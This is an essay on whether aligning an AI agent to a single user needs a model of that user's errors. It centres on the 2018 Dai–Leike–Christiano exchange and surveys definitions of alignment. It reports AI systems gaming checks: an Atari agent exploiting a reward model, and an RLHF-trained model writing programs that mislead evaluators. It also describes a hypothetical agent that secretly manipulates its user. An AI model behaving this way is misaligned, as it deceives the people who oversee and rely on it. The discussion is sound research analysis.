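# Does aligning an AI agent to one user require a model of that user's failures?

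## The question and the exchange that raised it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people they work for would want. Much of it starts from the simplest case, one system working for one person. Under many definitions, the system counts as aligned if it does what the person wants or, in alignment researcher Paul Christiano's version, if it is trying to. But people misjudge things. The question is whether such a definition makes sense without some account of how the person's judgement can go wrong, and whether the system needs that account too.

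Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to invest her savings. She has only ever held bank accounts and a broad share fund, and has correctly learned from them that products whose value rises more smoothly are usually safer. She tells the agent to find the smoothest returns it can. The agent compares thousands of products and proposes a private fund that has gained almost exactly one per cent a month for nine years. She likes the chart and approves the purchase. The returns are smooth because the fund's manager makes them up, and she loses her money.

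The agent did not disobey her. It understood the instruction, had no aim of its own and got her approval before it acted. A natural reply is that she really wanted safety, and that a good agent would have treated smoothness only as a sign of safety. That may be right, but it assumes that there is a fact, independent of her judgement, that her judgement can get wrong. Such a fact is easy to identify when the subject is money, but much harder when it is her loyalties or her moral views.

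### Some basic notions

Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions on behalf of one person, the user. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are wanted more. If a user's function gives coffee 5, tea 3 and nothing to drink 0, an agent that maximises it brings coffee. If the coffee machine fails half the time and leaves the user with nothing, trying for coffee is worth 2.5 on average, so the agent brings tea. This average, with each outcome's number weighted by its probability, is the action's expected utility.

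Expected utility theory covers how to combine the numbers but not what they should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to using it as the basis of alignment because it has no test for which preferences are acceptable. For example, a user can rank the fraudulent fund above every honest one without breaking any of the theory's rules.

Nobody can write down a real person's utility function, so engineers train a substitute called a reward model, which predicts how the person would rate an agent's behaviour. The user gives feedback on samples of behaviour, and the reward model learns to reproduce that feedback. The agent then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to behave in ways the reward model scores highly.

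Any learned function can fail badly on inputs unlike those in its training data, a problem that researchers call distributional shift. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page on a personal wiki, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office.

A reward model has the same weakness, and an agent seeking high scores can find it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints a result from Atari games in which the experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent learned to exploit the reward model, which gave it higher and higher scores as training went on while its actual game score collapsed.

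### The exchange of late 2018

That paper prompted Wei Dai's argument. Jan Leike and five co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote it as a research agenda and submitted it on 19 November 2018. They put the "agent alignment problem" as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" A solution is a policy whose behaviour accords with those intentions, where a policy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

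They proposed reward modelling, which rested on two assumptions. The first was that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second was that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, so a user can train an agent to do things the user could not do alone.

Leike and colleagues also set aside three questions they considered important: whose preferences should count, how to weigh one user's preferences against another's, and when an agent should disobey. They wanted to focus on the technical problem of aligning one agent with one user.

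When an outcome is too technical for the user to judge unaided, or its effects take too long to appear, the paper proposes that agents with simpler jobs help with the judging. For example, one agent might check the experiments in a research paper before the user rates it as a whole. When the reward model receives an input unlike its training data, the agent could defer to the human or fall back on cautious choices. But the user still has the final say, and the paper offers much less for cases where the user sees the outcome well enough and judges it badly.

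The day after the submission, Vika (2018) announced the paper in *New safety research agenda*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety and decision theory, asked in the comments what the DeepMind team thought of the problem that we cannot safely assume the human user is "a generally safe agent". He wrote that we know people to be safe only over a narrow range of inputs and environments. They might well become unsafe if something moved them quickly and far outside that range, and a very intelligent AI could do this while rebuilding the user's surroundings to earn its reward.

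Dai treated the user as another system that had learned from limited data. He later used the term "human safety problems" for the ways people, like machine-learning systems, go wrong on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. He allowed that the problem could be classed as reward hacking, where an agent collects more reward than its designers meant by exploiting loopholes in whatever determines the reward. This could apply because the user's judgement is part of what determines the reward. But the paper's section on reward hacking did not mention this case, and he asked whether solving it was part of the agenda, or DeepMind's responsibility at all.

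Leike called it "an obviously important problem". He wrote that anyone who puts a human in the loop has to be confident that the human is aligned, or at least notices when their own judgement is unreliable and then uses a fallback process or asks for help. DeepMind was thinking about this problem, but the paper didn't cover it. The paper focused on a single agent and a single user because its authors thought that was the hardest technical aspect of alignment.

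Dai, also commenting on Vika's post, replied with two objections. The milder one concerns the division of labour. He did not think it natural to exclude human safety problems from the one-agent, one-user problem, since there are probably ways to deal with them within it. For instance, an agent serving one person could be careful about what it shows that person.

Dai's other objection is the one that matters here. He wrote that without understanding how humans are unsafe and what to do about it, it is hard even to define the problem of aligning one agent to one user in a way that makes sense. If he is right, Leike had not isolated a hard part of a larger problem to work on first, because that part cannot be clearly defined without saying something about the part Leike set aside.

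Dai illustrated this with a user that is itself an AI. This user has learned a partial utility function, which gives reasonable outputs for a narrow region of inputs and a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation everywhere else. A second agent tries to help the user by optimising over this function, and ends up outside the region where the outputs are reasonable. The second agent would still count as aligned to the user under a naive definition that ignores the user's own lack of safety. Dai thought many people would find this intuitively unacceptable.

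It is useful that the imagined user is an AI. This user has a learned function that works in some situations and not in others, and the example mentions no true preferences behind that function for an agent to discover. With a human user, it is easy to assume that such preferences exist and that a cleverer agent would find them.

The mixture of outputs also matters. A helper can tell from an "I don't know" that it has gone too far, but it can't tell from a random extrapolation, which comes in the same form as a good answer. Leike's condition, that humans should realise when their judgement is unreliable, fits "I don't know" much better than it fits random extrapolation. The woman with the savings liked the fund's chart more than any she had seen, and she did not feel unsure about the fund.

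Dai ended with the most favourable reading of Leike's position he could find. On that reading, nobody yet knows how to align an agent even to a single user we assume is safe, and solving that easier problem might produce tools for the full one, or at least be good practice. If that was the idea, he wrote, researchers should say so and say which problems would remain after a success, to avoid making alignment look easier than it is.

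Leike posted no answer under that comment. He presented the agenda again in *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), his slides for the BAGI 2019 meeting, and kept the same scope of one agent and one user. He marked the questions of whose preferences count and when to disobey as important but deferred them. The question of when to disobey is closest to Dai's worry, since a user who is never wrong gives an agent little reason to disobey.

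### The argument in steps

Dai wrote a forum comment and not a proof. Set out in order, the reasoning in it comes to this:

1. A user's judgement is dependable only over a limited range of situations.
2. A capable agent that optimises by that judgement will often end up outside the range.
3. An agent that goes on optimising by the user's judgement out there is not serving the user.
4. No definition of alignment can say so without an account of where or how the user's judgement fails.
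5. Therefore a sensible definition of alignment to one user needs such an account.

The limited range in premise 1 is referred to below as the user's reliable region. Dai describes it in two different ways. In his first comment, a narrow range is all we *know* to be safe, and a person might do well or badly beyond it. In the example of the machine user, the function really does give arbitrary answers outside the range. The first description is easier to accept, but the second supports the rest of the argument better, since an agent that relies on untested judgement is taking a risk, while one that relies on arbitrary judgement is acting on noise.

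Premise 2 covers every way an agent can leave the reliable region. The agent may search so many options that it finds one unlike anything the user has met, as happened with the savings. The rule about smooth returns would have worked well if the agent had compared only five bank accounts. The agent may also change the user's circumstances until familiar judgements no longer fit, which is the danger in Dai's first comment. The premise is about capable agents with many available actions. A weak agent, or one with few available actions, might never get far enough to cause trouble.

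Premise 3 is the intuition that Dai expected many people to share. It concerns what guides the agent's choices and not just how they turn out, because an agent that carefully chose an honest fund would still have served its user even if the fund lost money. Someone could reject the premise by holding that serving a person only means delivering the outcome their judgement ranks highest, which the agent did. The conclusion does not follow for anyone who holds this view.

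The Atari experiment helps show what premise 4 adds. The experimenters could tell that the agent was exploiting the reward model because they also had the game score, which did not depend on the model. But if the user's own judgement fails, and alignment is defined only by that judgement, there is no independent measure to check against. More feedback does not provide one. If the user sincerely approves of the fraudulent fund, a reward model that has learned her feedback perfectly will also give it a high reward.

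The same gap appears in a small proof in the paper. Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists by taking the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) that count as aligned behaviour, and defining a function that rewards the agent if and only if its history is in the set. If the set is not empty, an agent that is optimal for this reward behaves as it should. The proof is valid, but it takes the set as given. Dai's challenge is to say what puts a history in the set when the user's verdict on it is arbitrary.

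### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Dai writes of needing "an understanding" of how humans are unsafe, but does not say whether the person who writes the definition or the agent needs it. These are different claims, and people who argue about the subject easily confuse them.

The weak conclusion is only that the definition of alignment must refer to some standard by which the user can be wrong. That standard could be a list of the user's errors, but it could also be what the user would say with more information and time, the user's health, or the judgements the user makes inside the reliable region. Under any of these standards, doing what the user's judgement favoured is not enough to show that the agent is aligned.

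The strong conclusion is that the agent itself must have a model of this user's errors, that is, an account of how her beliefs, values and mistakes together produce what she says and does. This does not follow from the weak conclusion without the further premise that an agent can meet the standard only by modelling its user's errors.

That further premise is false in many ordinary cases. For example, a pharmacy machine that won't dispense any order above a fixed dose serves the patient's health, a standard by which the patient's request can be mistaken, but it contains no theory of why people ask for too much. Only the people who set the limit had to know which doses are dangerous. The savings agent could likewise have followed a rule against funds without audited accounts, or have left most of the money where it was. But such rules depend on a designer having foreseen the danger, and premise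 2 is about agents that reach situations nobody prepared for. Much of the case for the strong conclusion depends on how often that happens and whether general caution is enough when it does.

The strong conclusion also comes in degrees, because an agent can know where a user's judgement fails without knowing how. An agent that knows only that this user cannot judge private funds can avoid them or get a second opinion. One that knows she mistakes smooth returns for safety can work out what she would have chosen without the mistake. That takes far more knowledge of her, and it leaves the agent free to overrule her in a way that knowing only where her judgement fails does not.

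A model of the user's errors also does not make an agent aligned. The manager of the fraudulent fund understood such errors very well. He knew that people like her mistake smooth returns for safe ones, so he fabricated smooth returns.

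## What common definitions of alignment assume about the user

Dai's fourth premise is a claim about definitions of alignment in general, so testing it requires going through the definitions people use. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI system should align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats them as separate targets and compares them, mostly for the case of one person and one agent. He asks whether an agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user, and what it should do when the user lacks information or reasons badly.

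Dai's machine user is a test case for definitions of alignment. Its function gives sensible answers in familiar situations and arbitrary answers in unfamiliar ones. Is a helper aligned if it maximises this function and ends up in unfamiliar situations as a result?

### Instructions and intentions

The simplest target on Gabriel's list is instructions, meaning that "the agent does what I instruct it to do". This assumes that the user can state a command worth carrying out literally. King Midas failed to do so when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it. Gabriel adds a case from the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to get a high score by going in circles and never finished the race.

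In both cases somebody chose the wrong words or the wrong score and could recognise the mistake once its effects appeared. Dai's problem remains even when the user words everything perfectly. If the machine user tells the helper to maximise its function, the helper obeys and is aligned under this definition.

The 2024 post *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* accepts that result. It defends following instructions as the target for AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above human level. It concedes that this makes one difficulty worse, because people stay in control, with their "power struggles and other foolishness". The hope is that they will do better with advice from increasingly wise systems. The post therefore treats failings like those Dai worries about as a problem for society that technical alignment leaves unsolved.

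Aligning an agent with the user's intentions ("the agent does what I intend it to do") avoids Midas's problem, because he never intended to turn his food into gold. Leike and colleagues chose this target, and their two assumptions show what it presupposes.

Some people who use common definitions of alignment think a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately. They reason that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning has already picked up fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. But a user's intentions can't be checked independently, whereas a photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the labeller thinks.

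They also assume that for many tasks judging is easier than doing. Easier can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, though they think the assumption holds again if the user wants an explanation with the answer. But a judgment can be easier to make and still be wrong. The woman with the savings found it much easier to judge the fund's chart than to build a portfolio, and she judged it wrongly.

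Whether her agent was aligned depends on how much her intention covers. If it covers safety as well as smooth returns, the agent failed to do what she intended, and defining alignment by intentions improves on defining it by instructions. The machine user is a harder case because Dai gives it no wider purpose behind the function. Either the function's output counts as the intention and the helper is aligned, or the machine has no intention in the unfamiliar region and the definition doesn't determine whether the helper is aligned.

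*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, similarly distinguishes an AI that reaches the decision a person favours from one that reasons from the person's values. Shared reasoning mattered most when people wanted advice, and neither kind of match guaranteed that they would let the AI act for them. This is some evidence that people want more from an agent than agreement with their choices, but it doesn't show what they would want when their own values give no clear answer.

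### Sharing the user's preferences

Other definitions require the agent to want what the user wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects this view, which it states as the rule that an agent with one principal should "maximize the satisfaction of the preferences of that human". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment at a very high level as "the degree of overlap between the way two agents rank different outcomes". By this description, an agent that wants only for the user's desires to be satisfied would be maximally aligned.

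*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) identifies the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the best-known supporter of aligning AI with preferences. In his principles for AI, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it learns them from what people do. An assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea. The user and the agent receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. The agent assigns a probability to each function the user might have and picks the action with the highest expected utility across them.

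Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the user values coffee at 5 and tea at 3, and a 30 per cent chance that the user values tea at 5 and coffee at 0. Coffee is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average, and tea is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. The agent brings tea, even though the user probably prefers coffee.

This agent is uncertain only about which function the user has. It assumes that the user's function, whatever it turns out to be, is the right thing to maximise. Dai's example challenges this assumption. Under it, a helper that exactly copies the machine user's arbitrary answers is as aligned as an agent can be, because the two rank outcomes in the same way.

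Matching a person's preferences isn't always the best way to help them, even when those preferences are sound. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) mathematically models a person choosing an item with an assistant's help. Under some conditions, the person does better with an assistant that swaps two items in their ranking than with one that ranks everything exactly as they do. "Better" here means better by the person's own values, so the model allows for bad choices but not bad preferences.

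### The user's interests

The targets so far all come from the user's mind, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or irrational. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal by their choices are not enough for robust alignment. These preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (fitted to poor circumstances). Many people who write about these definitions therefore already accept Dai's weak conclusion for such preferences.

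One response is to serve the user's interests. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) reproduces a version of Gabriel's list that defines this as doing "what is in my interest, or what is best for me, objectively speaking". The user can be wrong about what is best for her, so under this definition the savings agent did not serve its user, regardless of what she approved. Dai's helper probably fails too, but we can't be sure without knowing what is good for the machine, and the only feature described is a function with gaps in it.

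The same problem arises with people. Suppose the woman wants to lend her savings to a brother who may never repay her. An agent that serves her interests might refuse the transfer, and she could fairly reply that she knows the risk and that he is her brother. The definition assumes that someone can tell her good apart from her wishes, and it gives that person or machine a reason to overrule her. Gabriel's list also includes a compromise between preferences and interests, which is to do what an idealised version of the user, rational and informed, would want.

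Askell and colleagues use two of these targets in one appendix. They describe alignment at a high level in terms of the user's desires, but define helpfulness as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. They say they have not settled which ranking of outcomes matters, and list preferences, idealised preferences, well-being and ethical rankings as candidates. A helper that matches arbitrary preferences is aligned if outcomes are ranked by preferences, but may be badly misaligned if they are ranked by well-being.

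### Trying to do what the user wants

Paul Christiano's definition is different because it concerns the agent's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H (here, the user) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, knowing more about H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

Christiano explained this with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Read *de re* (about the thing), "A is trying to do what H wants" is false, because A is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want that. Read *de dicto* (about what is said), it is true, because A's goal is to do whatever H wants, and A is only mistaken about what that is. He intends the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned by his definition.

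An aligned agent can therefore make serious errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction, missing a harmful side effect or building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. In a discussion with Dai, Christiano accepted that an AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want, and thought any sensible definition would allow for that. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because it knows that people don't want this.

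As a safeguard, the definition also requires an aligned agent to try to do what H wants in the way it finds out what H likes. Before it asks which fruit to buy, the agent should weigh the annoyance of being asked against the importance of the choice to H and its own confidence in its guess.

A helper that is unsure of its user's preferences can ask about them, but this answers Dai only if the user knows what they are. Outside its reliable region, the machine user may reply with another random extrapolation. Asking also did not help in the savings example, where the agent asked and the woman said yes.

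The clause requires more of the agent if "what H wants" means something deeper than H's replies. Christiano told Dai that it does, and that he had in mind an idealised notion of wanting that he found hard to define. His post calls "What H wants" "even more problematic" than "trying", and treats clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem. An agent aiming at the idealised notion would treat a random extrapolation as poor evidence of what the user wants, provided it could recognise that the extrapolation was random.

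But this implies Dai's weak conclusion. If H's judgement can be wrong about what H wants in the idealised sense, the definition already refers to a standard by which H can be mistaken, without specifying that standard.

Dai's helper is still aligned on this account if it believes that the function describes what its user wants. A second helper that behaved identically but had the function itself as its goal would not be aligned. Dai describes an agent that "tries to help this user", which fits the first helper. So the definition counts this helper as aligned, which Dai thought many people would find unacceptable. That result is easier to accept here, though, because Christiano uses "aligned" to mean that an agent has the right motive, and such an agent can still do a lot of harm.

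### What Dai objected to

Christiano and Dai argued about this definition before and after the post appeared. One of Dai's objections was about users who misunderstand their own values. If such a user asks for something harmful, an agent that does it is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in the sense the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used, where an aligned system reliably pursues beneficial goals.

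Christiano replied that doing what H wants is a beneficial goal, even if an agent with false beliefs adopts harmful subgoals. He said nobody could require an agent to have no harmful subgoals, because it would need perfect knowledge of the world. Much of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "want", which Dai had taken in its ordinary sense. Dai thought other readers would too, since in everyday speech both "wants" and "values" mean what a person currently believes they want. He asked Christiano to add an adjective when using the word in its idealised sense.

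Dai's other objection was about how far an AI can misjudge what its user wants and still count as aligned. Suppose an AI uses a fixed procedure to work out what its user wants. The procedure works well in general but misses the fact that the user objects to creating simulated minds that suffer. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned agent. Dai pointed out that such errors vary in size and that at some point the agent can no longer be said to be trying to do what the user wants, but he could not tell where that point was.

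He proposed a more exact definition, which would measure the share of the greatest possible value that an AI would achieve with unlimited computing power. Christiano rejected it because unlimited computing power would remove the difficulties that matter in practice, such as an AI's imperfect models of people. Christiano did not have a more formal definition, thought nobody else had a convincing one, and suspected there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

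A helper might treat every number its user produces as the user's deepest wish and never consider any other explanation. Its behaviour could be the same whether it is trying to do what the user wants and doing it badly, or just has the numbers as its goal. If trying to serve someone requires at least some idea that the person can be wrong, then a minimal user model is part of intent alignment. Christiano's definition doesn't settle whether trying requires this.

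His post defends the narrow scope because broader definitions include many subproblems that are "much less urgent" and probably need "totally different techniques". A researcher could accept both as reasons to work on motives first and still agree with Dai that the definition is unclear until someone says what H's wants are.

### The people who train the agent and the user it serves

Christiano later divided the problem in another way. He proposed training AI by iterated amplification, which he outlined in the comments on Vika's post. One step makes an agent more capable, for example by splitting a hard task into pieces and calling on the agent for each. A second step trains a faster agent to match the result, and the two steps repeat.

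In this scheme, some people train the system to reason in a way that stays open to correction, and the finished system later serves a user. Christiano pictured an engineer at Google as the trainer and a visitor to google.com as the user.

He held that intent alignment requires solving the trainers' failures, because these can corrupt the agent's motives. Trainers can be taught to make fewer mistakes, but most mistakes will remain, so the method should also tolerate them. He regarded the user's failures as a different problem. A trained supervisor can replace a careless trainer but not the user, because the aim is to do what this particular user wants. For users he suggested other measures, such as research on how people deliberate well, AI systems that are better at helping people work out what they want, and safer default settings in products that could manipulate them.

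This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all human error belongs to one problem, but it supports Leike's position less than it seems to. In the reward modelling that Leike and colleagues propose, one person does both jobs. When that person's judgement fails, the failure directly affects the agent's training, so by Christiano's standard it has to be solved.

In chatbot training, the roles of user and evaluator are more separate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people who compare answers for developers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than stating their own preferences as users. A user's mistake can still do damage after training. Christiano admitted that a lot could go wrong before AI systems become good enough to do most of the thinking about the problem.

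### Trying or succeeding, stated wishes or true goals

Much of the disagreement comes from two choices that a definition has to make. It can require the agent to try or to succeed, and it can refer to the wishes the user states or to the user's true goals. Together they give four combinations, which the savings case illustrates:

| | The user's stated wishes | The user's true goals |
|---|---|---|
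| **The agent tries** | It looks for the smoothest returns. | It looks for a way to keep her money safe. |
| **The agent succeeds** | It finds the smoothest returns. | Her money is safe. |

The agent in the story did everything in the left-hand column and, if it took her words at face value, nothing in the right-hand column. Christiano's definition belongs in the top row, but its column depends on how idealised the "wants" in it are. This is why he and Dai misunderstood each other for so long.

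Some users want the agent to find out their true goals and pursue them. If all users did, the right-hand column would be unnecessary. But others want the agent to do as it is told, and Dai noted that a user with mistaken ideas about values might not want an agent to pursue the true values. For these users the columns differ, and a definition has to choose between them.

The machine user is another reason to doubt the right-hand column. Dai's description gives it no true goals outside the reliable region, so a definition that depends on such goals may refer to nothing there.

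### Are preferences the right starting point?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to the whole family of definitions that start from preferences. It describes a "preferentist" approach that combines four views, although not everyone who takes the approach holds all of them:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
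- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard.
- Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

The paper's main objection is that preferences are not basic. People construct them from their values and reasons, and do so differently in different contexts. A person may willingly trade price against quality when buying groceries without having a rate at which they would trade a friendship for money. Preferences also change. An agent can aim at the newer preferences if they changed because the person learned something. But if the person has come to care about different things, neither set is better informed, and the instruction to satisfy "the person's preferences" no longer specifies one thing to do.

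The paper proposes that an agent should instead meet the standards of its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume certainty about a person's preferences, doesn't carry them into a new context without good reason, and helps the person choose well while leaving hard choices to them. Such an assistant also respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself.

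Dai's helper fails this standard because it applied a function that worked in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. The definition gives that result without a list of the user's errors, but someone still has to specify when extending a preference is unwarranted. In Dai's example, that means specifying where the machine user's answers stop being meaningful. Applying the role-based definition therefore still requires knowing where the user's judgement fails, though it may not require knowing why.

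### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have not settled on a definition of alignment. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three ideas in use among machine-learning researchers. Under one, an AI is aligned if it "does that which we want it to do". Their summary makes the developer's intentions the target, so the user's wishes may not be the ones that count. Under another, an AI is misaligned if it contributes to harmful trends in society. This standard does not depend on what the user wants, but an agent could wipe out one person's savings without affecting society.

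Under the remaining definition, which concerns AI takeover, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This comes closest to classifying Dai's helper as misaligned, since the helper optimises for effects that nobody has sensibly judged to be good. But whether an effect is "undesirable" depends on who is judging, and the machine user's function may give those effects its highest score.

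LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows his definition from the economics of delegation. An alignment problem can arise when the agent's objective departs from "the true objective of the principal(s)", or when either side has information that the other lacks. The second condition fits the savings case well, since the agent had compared thousands of products and the woman had seen one chart. It doesn't cover the machine user, which could have every fact about an outcome and still give it an arbitrary number. Only the first condition could cover that case, and the definition doesn't specify what makes an objective true.

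*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) is more specific about where users go wrong. It argues that approval is a poor measure of competence, because models that learn from approval also learn to agree with mistaken users. It proposes grading advice by its outcome, judged against the user's goal. The savings agent fails this test despite its user's approval, because she wanted safety and her money is gone.

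On this view, the user is an authority on goals but fallible about how to reach them, which suits most practical tasks. Dai's machine user doesn't fit, because its arbitrary answers are about the outcomes themselves. People may not fit neatly either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If an agent is aligned whenever it satisfies the preferences a person expresses, an agent that has shaped what the person wants can count as aligned just as one that respects the person does. An agent that taught the machine user to give high scores to whatever the agent already planned to do would match its user's function perfectly.

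## The ways in which a user's judgement can fail

Dai's first premise is that a user's judgement is dependable only in a limited range of situations. Judgement can fail in different ways, and an agent would need different knowledge to correct each kind of failure. A misinformed user needs the correct fact, but someone torn between two goals may already have all the facts.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that alignment training depends on human judgement at every stage. It names five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they struggle to check work beyond their expertise. The paper covers the supervision of AI in general, so it includes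 disagreement between people and the amount of AI output to check.

For an agent with one user, it helps to distinguish six failures of judgement: false beliefs, work too complex for the user to judge, bias and noise, internal conflict, cases on which the user has no verdict, and persuasive wrong arguments. The last two are not listed separately among the five bottlenecks, but they are closest to what worried Dai.

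### False beliefs

A factual mistake can make users choose badly by their own standards. Suppose a man with a cold asks an agent to get him antibiotics because he thinks they kill viruses. To correct him, the agent has to know that antibiotics work only on bacteria. It also has to know that his request depends on the mistake, since he might instead want the pills for a bacterial infection he hasn't mentioned.

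A false belief is usually the easiest failure to correct. The agent can tell the user that the belief is wrong and see whether he changes his mind, without a theory of how he came to hold it. But the agent has to be right, and the user has to be able to tell that it is.

### Work that is too complex to judge

A user can have a sensible goal and still be unable to tell good work from bad. For example, a shop owner asks for a program that calculates sales tax, tries it on three receipts and accepts it. The program goes wrong on refunds, which he never tried.

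Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of rewarding a model for passing this kind of check. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way to train language models on people's approval. Ten students experienced in Python judged programs that a small coding model wrote before and after training with this reward. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators rely on a few simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

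After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the later programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that training on an imitation of people's checks caused the damage. The exact percentages may not carry over to current systems, since the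 models were small ones from 2023 and the students had limited time.

Expertise helps only partly. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts who rate teaching videos could spot errors planted in an AI system's ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong.

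To correct for this failure, an agent needs a way to check the work that doesn't depend on the user's approval. It also needs to know roughly where the user's own checks stop working, though not why. A thorough set of tests would be enough to check the tax program, but some work can't be checked independently of human approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses AI systems that do alignment research, where someone has to judge from a set of experiments whether a system is safe. It warns that on the hardest tasks of this kind, human approval "does not indicate correctness". The agent may then be no better than its user at judging the work.

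### Bias and noise

A user's judgements can be biased, meaning that they tend to err in one direction, or noisy, meaning that she judges the same case differently on different occasions. A user who scores long reports too highly, whatever they contain, is biased. Her scores are noisy if she gives the same report seven out of ten in the morning and five in the afternoon.

Group votes help to separate random errors from shared ones, because random errors tend to cancel out and shared errors do not. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers, using online research. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time, so some of the individual errors were noise. The vote still got nearly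 a fifth of the sentences wrong. More raters might have corrected some of those errors, but not the ones that most people make.

The programming study contains stronger evidence of shared errors. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between an evaluator's verdict and the program's actual correctness was 0.49. If evaluators had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. They must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they ran similar simple tests.

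An agent can reduce noise in a user's answers without understanding where it comes from, by asking the same question on different days and averaging the answers. Averaging does not remove bias, because the agent would need to know the bias's direction and strength to correct it. Copying what people do does not remove bias either, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that fitting AI to observed human behaviour builds human biases into the models. The agent also has to tell a bias from a preference, since a user who chooses long reports may simply like them.

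### Conflict within one person

People also have conflicting desires. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, argues that most alignment proposals neglect this. In its toy model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns the parts' wishes into action. "What the user wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the individual parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

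According to the post, most definitions of alignment used in proposals imply that people are not aligned with themselves, or leave it unclear whether they are.

Two examples show how an agent can go wrong. In one, a user asks for help to be more productive at work. The agent follows the request, which is the mechanism's output, and makes the user stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. In the other, a user asks for a good place to go on holiday with a partner. The agent looks past the request to the mechanism's parts, simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

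Much of the problem with the holiday agent is that it hides its reasoning, and a more honest agent could raise the subject with the user. The productivity case is harder to fix, because a user under pressure at work might agree to the change if the agent proposed it.

A developer could instead train a large model to represent the whole person and then give each part more capacity to think. The post's objection is that the result would depend on which of the person's wishes the model can easily represent and on how each part changes as it thinks more. Bargaining between the parts has a similar weakness. The post cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. For the outcome to be one where no party could do better without another doing worse, the machine must over time favour the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes. A part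 of someone that cared about the right things but understood the world poorly would gradually lose influence. Asking people how to settle their inner conflicts may not help, because they can be in conflict about that too.

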